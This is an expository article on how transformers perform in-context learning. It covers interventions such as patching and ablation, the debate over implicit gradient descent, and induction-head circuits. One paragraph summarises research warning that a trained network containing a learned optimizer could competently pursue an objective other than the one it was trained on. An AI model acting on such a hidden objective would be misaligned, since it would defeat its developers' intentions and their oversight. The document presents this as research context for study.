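# Task vectors, function vectors and induction heads as alternatives to implicit optimization in in-context learning

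## What is in-context learning, and how can one look inside a model while it happens?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task that its prompt shows by example, with no change to the model's weights. Take the prompt

> hot → cold, up → down, dark →

A capable model continues with "light". The prompt never mentions antonyms, and answering does not change the model's weights. Each complete pair is a demonstration, and the final "dark" is the query. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, popularised the term "in-context learning". It contrasted the method with fine-tuning, which updates the weights, typically using thousands of labelled examples. Its few-shot prompts held roughly 10 to 100. Brown, Mann and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch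 as it processes the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. Much of the later dispute about mechanisms concerns this question.

### From prompt to prediction

GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word, arrow and comma counts as one token, the antonym prompt has ten. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each of the ten positions then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. A hidden state is the value of the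 residual stream at one position after a given layer.

Each layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Writing $h_\ell$ for the hidden states after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

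leaving out some rescaling steps (layer normalisation). Because every step only adds, the last hidden state at a position is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that any component wrote there. The sum can be long. Llama 2 7B, one of the models in Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, so the hidden state at the final arrow adds up 1,024 head outputs, 32 MLP outputs and one embedding.

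Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three matrices, which yields an attention query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (The attention query has nothing to do with the query "dark"; the two terms merely collide.) At position $t$ the head compares its attention query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

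$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the attention query, often 64 or 128, and $W_O$ is a matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. The attention query and the keys determine how much weight the head puts on each token, while the values and $W_O$ determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. At the final arrow, one head might put nearly all its weight on "dark", while another divides its weight between "cold" and "down". Two heads could also have identical attention weights but move different information, one the meaning of a word and the other only its part of speech.

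The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the hidden state into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to the original size. According to Barez and colleagues, attention usually routes information, while MLPs transform it or retrieve facts. For the antonym prompt, that would mean, very roughly, that attention heads bring "dark" and some information about the task to the final arrow, and MLPs help turn the combination into "light".

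After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the final hidden state is a sum, the logit of "light" is also a sum of contributions from individual components, if one treats the final rescaling as fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this contribution the component's direct effect. A component can also affect the logit indirectly, through later components that use its output.

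The model's architecture narrows down where to look for the effect of the demonstrations. Attention heads read only from the current and earlier positions, so the hidden states at "cold" and "down" contain no information about "dark". The weights are the same with or without demonstrations, so the demonstrations can affect the answer only through activations, the numbers the model computes anew for each prompt. Attention heads must carry information from the demonstrations to the last positions of the prompt, but what that information is remains an open question.

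### Interventions and what they can prove

Researchers can record all of these activations, but a recording shows only what information is present at some point in the network, not whether the output depends on it. Most of the evidence on in-context learning therefore comes from interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model during a run and observe what happens to the prediction.

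Ablation, the bluntest of them, replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the rest of the network. If the model no longer answers "light" once a head is ablated, the head was necessary on that prompt, but it is harder to establish what the head contributed. It may have carried the antonym relation, or it may only have registered the arrow format or the fact that the words are English.

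A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret, because later components can change their output in a way that partly makes up for the missing one. Rushing and Nanda study this effect, which is called self-repair. In their worked example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but the logit drops by only 0.2 when they ablate the head. The rest of the network makes up the other 0.3, so the drop alone would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour for whole attention layers. Some of the compensation doesn't require a backup component, because removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual-stream vector, and the normalisation before the output then scales up what remains.

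Activation patching is more selective. One runs the model on a first prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites the corresponding activation with the saved one. For the antonym prompt a useful partner is a shuffled-label prompt such as "hot → down, up → cold, dark →", which keeps the words and the format but no longer shows the task. A head that tracks only the format should produce much the same output on both, so patching it should change little. The usual score is the share of the difference that the patch recovers,

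$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{shuffled}}}{M_{\text{intact}} - M_{\text{shuffled}}},$$

where $M$ might be the logit of "light" minus the logit of some wrong answer. A value near 1 means that the patch restored the behaviour, and a value near 0 that it did nothing.

Copying an activation from the intact prompt into the shuffled one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show how the two tests can disagree. If the output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not recover the answer because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no visible effect. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore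 miss both components.

Restoration also doesn't show how the network computed the relevant information, a limitation that matters a good deal for the dispute over in-context learning. A hidden state from layer 15 already contains the results of all the layers before it. If patching it in brings back "light", we can conclude that the relevant information was there by layer 15.

One can also patch a whole hidden state or only certain directions within it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take the whole state as their reference because copying it requires no training and transfers only what the network itself computed at that place. They prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the remainder pushes the output the other way. This applies to methods trained to pick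 out part of a state, where patching that part alone often shifts the prediction more than patching the whole state and so looks like a purer result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that a patch along a chosen direction can also activate a pathway that is dormant in normal operation.

Patching the whole state at a single position doesn't block information from other positions. After a patch at the final arrow of a shuffled-label prompt, attention heads in later layers can still read from the shuffled pairs earlier in the prompt. Patching into a zero-shot prompt, just "dark →", avoids this problem because the prompt has no demonstrations.

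Instead of overwriting a hidden state one can add a vector to it,

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The original content stays and the vector comes on top. Suppose that adding $v$ to zero-shot prompts makes the model answer with antonyms, including for words that appeared in none of the prompts from which $v$ came. Then $v$ is sufficient to set off the task, and the knowledge that "light" is the opposite of "dark" presumably sits in the weights, since $v$ came from prompts without either word.

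Even when adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state has the intended effect, the model may not rely on $v$ when it processes real demonstrations. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give an algebraic reason. For small $\alpha$, the change in the logits is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. If some nonzero vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$, to first order. They argue that large models commonly have such directions, in which case infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and the success of one doesn't show that the model itself uses it.

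Interventions can also put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc of natural states of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of a point on its right edge, $(r, 0)$, with the second coordinate of a point on its top edge, $(0, r)$, gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. This may be harmless if later layers are insensitive to the difference. But the hybrid state may also produce the expected answer through circuits that ordinary prompts never engage, making the experiment appear to confirm a mechanism that the model does not normally use. A whole hidden state copied from a real prompt is at least a state the network does produce, though perhaps never in the context where it is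 inserted.

### Two quantities under one name

It also matters what one measures before and after an intervention, and here researchers have used "in-context learning" for two different quantities.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that the model answers correctly after a few demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt use ten demonstrations followed by one query whose correct answer does not appear in the prompt.

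The other quantity is measured on ordinary text rather than on a particular task. It uses the loss at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Loss tends to fall as the context grows. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) subtracted the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, averaged the difference over many texts, and called the result the in-context learning score. They say the choice of positions is somewhat arbitrary. The 500th token is near the end of a 512-token context, and the first 50 tokens are normally enough to identify the language and type of document. Yin and Steinhardt reverse the subtraction, so that a higher number means more benefit from context, and rename the quantity token-loss difference to avoid confusion.

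The two measures can easily diverge, so a head whose removal damages one need not matter for the other. A surname that occurs at token 80 of a news story and again at token 500 is easier to predict the second time, which lowers the loss late in the text although the story contains no task. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, point out that a measure of this kind captures every way earlier text helps to predict later text, from resolving pronouns to following instructions. They treat few-shot learning as a fairly narrow case, in which parallel relations between inputs and outputs constrain the next output. A few-shot prompt of ten antonym pairs plus a query, at four tokens a pair, is 42 tokens long, so it would end before the 50th token. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but they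 acknowledge that it fails to isolate specific behaviours.

### Three candidate accounts

For few-shot prompts, there are three main accounts of what information passes from the demonstrations to the answer. The first is copying. Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token, or in a looser version something similar to it, and raise the probability of whatever followed it there. Literal copying cannot produce "light", because the prompt does not contain that word. The second account is that the demonstrations trigger a task the model already learned in training. Attention heads condense the examples into a vector (called a task vector or a function vector, depending on how researchers extract it), and later layers carry out the corresponding task on "dark". The third account, implicit optimization, is that the model fits parameters to the examples.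 During the forward pass, the single run from prompt to prediction, it adjusts a set of internal parameters to reduce the error on the demonstrations, for instance through steps equivalent to gradient descent, and then applies the fitted rule to the query. The model's weights stay fixed, and the fitted parameters exist only as activations. Fitting and triggering could both be happening, since a vector that triggers a task could also hold the result of a fitting process.

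## What does it mean to say that a model runs gradient descent on its prompt, and do language models do so?

Language models acquire their weights through gradient descent. A training program measures how wrong the network's predictions are on a batch of text, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Under implicit optimization, the forward pass would run a second, much smaller version of this procedure, with the demonstrations in the prompt as its training data.

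### Three tests

Almost any improvement from demonstrations can look like learning from the outside, so the claim that a model runs gradient descent on its prompt needs conditions on the model's internal computation. Three seem necessary. First, the network must have an internal parameter, a quantity stored in its activations or implied by them, that defines a rule from inputs to outputs, and it must apply that rule to the query. Second, it must compute an error, the difference between the rule's outputs for the demonstrated inputs and the outputs given in the prompt. Third, it must update the parameter based on that error, so that the rule changes only when it fits the demonstrations poorly. A model that recognises antonym pairs and activates a stored antonym task may well have something like an internal parameter, but it does not compute an error.

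*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) also defines an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The distinction matters for safety because a trained network that contains an optimizer could optimize where its programmers never intended it to, and for an objective other than the one they trained it on. The two objectives might agree on all the training data and differ only in new situations, where the network would competently pursue the wrong one.

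### A gradient step inside an attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer can carry out a gradient step on a linear regression problem. Each demonstration is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, the rule is $\hat y = Wx$, and the error over $N$ demonstrations is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

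One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^{\top},$$

and therefore changes the prediction for a query input $x_q$ by

$$\Delta W x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

This last expression has the form of attention without the softmax. The product $x_i \cdot x_q$ corresponds to the match between a key and the attention query, and the residual $y_i - Wx_i$ to the value. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore drop the softmax, which makes the attention linear, and put each demonstration's input and output in one token. They choose key and attention-query matrices that extract the inputs, a value matrix that computes the residual with its sign reversed, and an output matrix that multiplies by $\eta/N$.

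The layer changes the demonstrated outputs instead of storing the new $W$. It subtracts from each output the part that the update accounts for, turning $(x_i, y_i)$ into $(x_i, y_i - \Delta W x_i)$. Another layer of the same kind can then take the next step using these new pairs.

Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), where each output is twice its input. The query is 3, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2, so $\eta/N = 0.1$. The query's token starts as (3, 0), and its second entry accumulates the negative of the prediction.

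| After layer | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Query token | Implied weight | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Every layer halves the distance to the correct answer, 6.

The first layer only computes a sum of the demonstrated outputs, each weighted by the match between its input and the query. With a weight of zero, the residuals are the outputs themselves, 2 and 4, so the prediction is $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$. Statisticians call this kind of estimate kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues themselves point out that one step from zero is equivalent to it. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a study of transformers trained on regression prompts,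 includes a similar estimate among its simple baselines, using the average of the products $y_i x_i$ as the weight.

The remaining error first affects the update in the second layer. A weight of 1 gives outputs of 1 and 2 for the demonstrated inputs, leaving residuals of 1 and 2, so the layer adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 3 + 2 \times 6) = 1.5$ to the prediction. If it repeated the first layer's sum without using the error, it would add 3 again, as would every later layer, and the prediction would keep growing from 3 to 6 to 9 and beyond. We therefore can't tell from a one-layer model that starts from zero whether updates depend on the error.

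### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it does not prove that training on regression problems produces them. The claim that training on ordinary text produces them is much stronger.

Existence proofs cover a range of algorithms. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer with softmax attention and MLPs can take a gradient step on a single demonstration over several layers. The network copies the input to the position of its output, multiplies it by the current weight, subtracts the correct output, multiplies the difference by the input, uses the result to update the weight, and passes the new weight on to the query. The hidden states contain the weight explicitly, so the internal parameter is easy to identify.

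The same paper has a construction for ridge regression, which penalises large weights and computes the best weight from a formula. With no penalty, the formula for the two demonstrations above gives $(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 2$, so the prediction is 6. Such a network has an internal parameter and reaches the smallest possible error without having to measure the error of a provisional rule and correct it. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) constructs attention weights that imitate a reinforcement learning update when the prompt contains scored outputs, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. If one architecture can implement all of these algorithms, its ability to implement gradient descent is weak evidence that a given model does so.

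Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a continual supply of regression problems, each with ten demonstrations, ten-dimensional inputs and a new random rule. They compared it with one gradient step, whose size they had tuned on 10,000 problems. The two made almost the same predictions, even on inputs larger than those in training, where both became less accurate in the same way. The trained weights also matched the constructed ones once the researchers corrected for a scale factor that cancels out inside the layer, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged.

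*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this match by proving that, for linear regression data, any weights that minimise the training loss of a one-layer linear-attention model implement one step of gradient descent. But that step starts from zero, so its prediction is also the similarity-weighted sum of the labels in the prompt.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a deeper network that applies the same linear attention layer twice. It did better than two ordinary gradient steps and matched a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps by a matrix $I - \gamma XX^{\top}$, where $X$ holds the demonstrated inputs and $\gamma$ is a single tuned number. The weights agreed with a construction here too, so this is the best case so far of a trained network that meets all three tests. A five-layer network with different weights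 in each layer also behaved like GD++, but only after the researchers tuned ten numbers to fit it, and their simple way of averaging the weights now raised the loss. Softmax attention and layer normalisation weakened the match further.

These models received each input already joined to its output, whereas in text the two are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues supplied inputs and outputs separately, a two-layer network first learned to copy each output next to its input and then matched one gradient step rather than two.

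Akyürek and colleagues trained full transformers on prompts of 40 examples with eight-dimensional inputs. The predictions of one-layer models were closest to those of a single gradient step, though still not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to exact least squares. When they added noise to the outputs, a large model's predictions followed the statistically optimal ridge solution for that amount of noise.

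They also trained probes, small networks that read a chosen quantity from the hidden states. In a four-dimensional problem, the sum of the products $y_i x_i$ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weight around layer 12. Probes did worse at recovering such quantities from a control model that always saw the same rule and had nothing to learn from its context. This is decent evidence that the model represents a parameter internally, though it may not use everything that a probe can read. The probes also don't show how the network got from the sum to the weight. Agreement with least squares doesn't identify the method either, since gradient descent converges to the same solution. In the worked example, ten steps of gradient descent already give 5.994.

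### The case for models trained on text

All of these networks saw nothing but regression prompts in training. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that ordinary language models do something similar, and they described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Their argument begins with an identity. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, it adds to the layer's weights a sum of products of error signals $e_i$ and training inputs $x_i$, so that the trained layer computes

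$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

The sum on the right is linear attention, with training inputs as keys and error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then apply the identity in reverse. If one drops the softmax, a head's output splits into a part that it would also produce for a zero-shot prompt and a part that comes from the demonstration tokens:

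$$W_{\text{zero-shot}}\,q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(W_{\text{zero-shot}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big) q .$$

Attending to the demonstrations thus has the same effect as changing a weight matrix, and Dai and colleagues call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct, but it holds for any values. In gradient descent, $e_i$ comes from an error and becomes zero once the layer's outputs are right, whereas in an attention head, $v_i$ is a token's hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix, and the derivation doesn't connect it to an error. Even a head that only copies a word from earlier in the prompt has meta-gradients in this sense. Rewriting the context as a weight update therefore doesn't show that the model measures an error. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) adds that linear attention differs from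 the softmax attention of practical transformers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and present the linear form as an approximation for qualitative analysis.

They also compared the two procedures on real tasks. They gave GPT-style models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters up to 32 demonstrations from each of six text classification datasets. They then fine-tuned the same models on the same demonstrations, in the same order, for a single pass, updating only the matrices that produce keys and values. On average, in-context learning correctly answered 86% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one. The two procedures also shifted the outputs of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, compared with roughly zero for random shifts.

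The figure for corrected queries is hard to interpret. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all queries correctly in context, so it is unsurprising that it correctly answered 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. The overlap is more striking on CB, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, where the model answered 87.5% of the corrected queries correctly but only 57.1% of all queries. However, CB had only 56 validation examples. The accuracies also suggest that in-context learning and fine-tuning are not equivalent. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score on SST-2 from 70.5% to 73.9%, while in-context learning raised it to 92.7%.

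Dai and colleagues also based an argument on momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward and often helps gradient descent. Adding an analogous term to attention raised average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the term also makes attention favour recent tokens, and they note that this is itself known to help language modelling.

### Untrained models score about as well

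Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length one before subtracting the zero-shot output, which leaves part of the zero-shot output in both differences and makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues calculate that two unrelated random shifts, if long enough, can reach a similarity of 0.25, higher than either average in the original paper. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

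They then ran the same comparison on networks with random weights, which cannot learn in context. On SST-2 the corrected similarity of attention outputs was 0.09 for the untrained network and 0.05 for the trained one. On MR, another set of film reviews, it was 0.18 and 0.17. Scores of this size therefore don't come from a learning procedure that the model acquired in training. Results were more mixed for changes in attention weights, where the trained model scored higher than the untrained ones on three of five datasets.

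Deutch and colleagues also raise an objection of principle, which they call layer causality. In a forward pass, layer 5 can use only the results of layers 1 to 4, but in fine-tuning its gradient depends on every layer above it, because the error is measured at the output and passed backwards. A single forward pass has no obvious way to imitate that. They tried a modified procedure in which each layer makes its own prediction and updates on its own error. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues suspect that side effects, such as the modified procedure's much larger updates, account for some of the gain.

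The objection applies only to what they call the strong correspondence, in which in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the transformer itself. Implicit optimization requires only the weaker correspondence found in the regression constructions, which fit a small separate function whose gradient has a simple formula. Layer causality does not prevent them from doing this.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on its own demonstrations

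Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tried to test both versions on a real language model, starting with the weights. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the key and attention-query matrices have ones along part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If inputs and outputs had 4,096 numbers each, the size of a token vector in LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. Shen and colleagues counted near-zero entries in LLaMA-7B and found far fewer. They also note that the constructed output matrix contains the factor $\eta/N$, so it would have to change with the number of demonstrations. In GPT-J, an older open model, few-shot accuracy barely moved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while the weights kept changing, which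 suggests that in-context learning doesn't require one particular set of weights.

Sparsity is the weakest of these points. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their construction is not unique, because only certain products of matrices matter. Rotating the keys and attention queries together fills in many of the zeros without changing any attention score. The count is therefore evidence against one choice of matrices, but a network could run the same algorithm with much denser ones.

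The order of the demonstrations provides a more serious argument. If in-context learning were equivalent to some training algorithm, reordering the examples would have to change both results by the same amount. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders. The probabilities of the next token varied far more across these orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two common variants that can depend on order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

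For their main comparison, Shen and colleagues used the datasets AG News, SST-2, CB and RTE, the last two of which test whether one statement follows from another. They either put one, two, four or eight demonstrations in LLaMA-7B's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 200 passes at each of four learning rates. They also fine-tuned only the value matrix of one late or one middle layer, since the constructions place the internal model in the value matrix and the probes of Akyürek and colleagues point to late layers. They compared accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how well the probabilities of the shared tokens agreed.

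In-context learning differed from every form of fine-tuning on all three measures. Reordering the demonstrations changed the model's ten most probable tokens much less than replacing in-context learning with any form of fine-tuning did. With a single demonstration, a different fine-tuning variant nearly matched in-context learning's accuracy on each dataset. The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning on AG News hardly changed across models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

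In most settings fine-tuning was also less accurate, and it needed many more examples to catch up:

| Dataset | Fine-tuning on 8 examples | Fine-tuning on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 512 examples performs about as well as in-context learning with a few. They suggest that the model may recognise the task from the demonstrations and use what it has already learned about that task. They could not test 512 demonstrations in the prompt because LLaMA's context window was too short.

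### How much this rules out

The experiments by Shen and colleagues make it very unlikely that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the whole model or on the value matrices they tried. The experiments are much weaker evidence against the idea that the model fits some internal parameter. They acknowledge that they could not search all possible subsets of the weights, and the parameter need not be a subset of the weights. In the constructions, it exists only in the activations or is implied by them, and fine-tuning a value matrix at best roughly approximates changing it.

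Order sensitivity doesn't settle the question either. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can process the demonstrations one after another, as it did in Dai and colleagues' work. For example, no single weight can fit both (1, 2) and (1, 4). If the weight starts at zero and the step size is 0.2, one step on each demonstration leaves it at 1.12 when (1, 2) comes first and at 1.04 when (1, 4) does. An internal learner that gave more weight to recent demonstrations would also depend on order, even if it averaged the error before every step. Shen and colleagues can answer that the sequential methods they ran were still less sensitive to order than in-context learning. This counts against those methods, but they applied them to the model's own weights, and an internal learner with far fewer parameters and larger steps could be much more sensitive.

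The low overlap of predicted tokens has a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, using different learning rates and numbers of passes, and most pairs had little overlap too. So two runs of gradient descent can overlap about as little as gradient descent and in-context learning do. As for the 512 examples, fine-tuning billions of weights on eight examples overfits easily, whereas a small internal model built on good features could need very few. Von Oswald and colleagues describe such a model, in which an MLP transforms the inputs and attention then fits a linear rule to the result, and show that it can learn sine waves from ten points.

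These replies leave implicit optimization possible but do not provide evidence for it. Dai, Deutch, Shen and their colleagues all compare in-context learning with explicit fine-tuning through predictions, attention outputs or attention weights. None of them locates an error signal inside a language model and changes it to see whether the model's answer also changes, as the tests require.

### A comparison with simple classifiers

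More recently, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, tested which simple learning method language models' answers resemble, rather than comparing them with fine-tuning. They compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with two classical classifiers on six text classification datasets. One was logistic regression, which they chose to represent gradient descent. The other was nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new text the most common label among the most similar known texts. For each query, they gave the classifiers the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training examples and put the same examples in the model's prompt.

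On AG News with ten examples, both classifiers reached an accuracy of 88% and the three language models reached 88% or 89%. The individual answers also agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 between GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour classifier (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Averaged over the datasets, the language models were close to both classifiers but slightly closer to nearest neighbours.

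Similar accuracy didn't always mean similar answers. On AuTexTification, a dataset for detecting machine-generated text, nearest neighbours scored 59% and GPT-4o-mini 58%, yet their kappa was only 0.09. On SST-2 the language model scored 92% and nearest neighbours 72%. Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute the differences to how relevant the retrieved examples are. They had a person judge relevance for a sample of queries. With 20 examples per prompt, a dataset's average relevance correlated at about 0.8 with the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours, but with six datasets this is only suggestive. They think that models rely on knowledge from training when the examples are of little use, which fits the language model's large lead on SST-2. They also caution that a nonlinear classifier trained by gradient descent might have come closer to the language models than logistic regression did.

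Even high agreement provides little evidence about the mechanism. After one gradient step from zero, the prediction is a similarity-weighted sum of the demonstrated outputs, so gradient descent and nearest neighbours are not fully distinct alternatives. They can be told apart when a rule has to extend beyond the examples. For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the nearest neighbour gives 4, while repeated gradient steps approach 6. Sorting news articles into four topics seldom requires such extrapolation. The prompt also contained only the retrieved neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour vote is simply the most frequent label in the prompt, which a model could produce by copying.

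## How do induction heads continue a pattern by copying?

Copying has the best-understood circuit of the three candidate accounts. After the sequence A B C A, an induction head raises the probability of B because B followed A the first time. It can do this for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it does not depend on stored statistics about which tokens tend to follow each other.

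### The circuit on A B C A

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. A head's attention weight on B depends on the hidden states at B and at the final A. In the first layer, the hidden state at B contains only B, so a first-layer head cannot favour B on the grounds that A came before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information to the hidden state at B before a later head can use it.

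This earlier head, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. At B, the stream now contains both "B" and "preceded by A". In a later layer, the induction head computes its attention query from the final A and its keys from the "preceded by" parts. Let $x_s$ be the embedding of the token at position $s$. The match between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$ is then roughly

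$$\text{score}(t, s) = x_t^{\top} M\, x_{s-1},$$

where $M$ combines the relevant weight matrices of the two heads. If $M$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is high when the token before position $s$ is the same as the current token. Suppose that a match scores 5 and everything else 0, and that the text begins with a start marker, as it usually does:

| Token | Token before it | Score against the final A | Attention weight |
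|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| A | start marker | 0 | 0.7% |
| B | A | 5 | 97.4% |
| C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| A (final) | C | 0 | 0.7% |

An induction head copies through its value path. The head attends to B because B follows A. The value matrix then reads B at that position, and the output matrix writes it to the final position in a form that raises B's logit.

Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of another mechanism that produces the same result in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position to the current A. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to B.

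Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how closely real heads in two-layer models follow this description and published the results as a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis replaced each head's attention weights with idealised ones and measured how much this recovered of the loss caused by ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attended only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

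### Scoring a head on random tokens

In ordinary text, a head might attend to B for many reasons, such as its grammar or its topic. Researchers therefore test heads on random tokens, where only repetition makes the next token predictable. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, use a sequence of $L$ random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The induction score of a head is its average attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed its first occurrence:

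$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} a_{L+i,\; i+1}.$$

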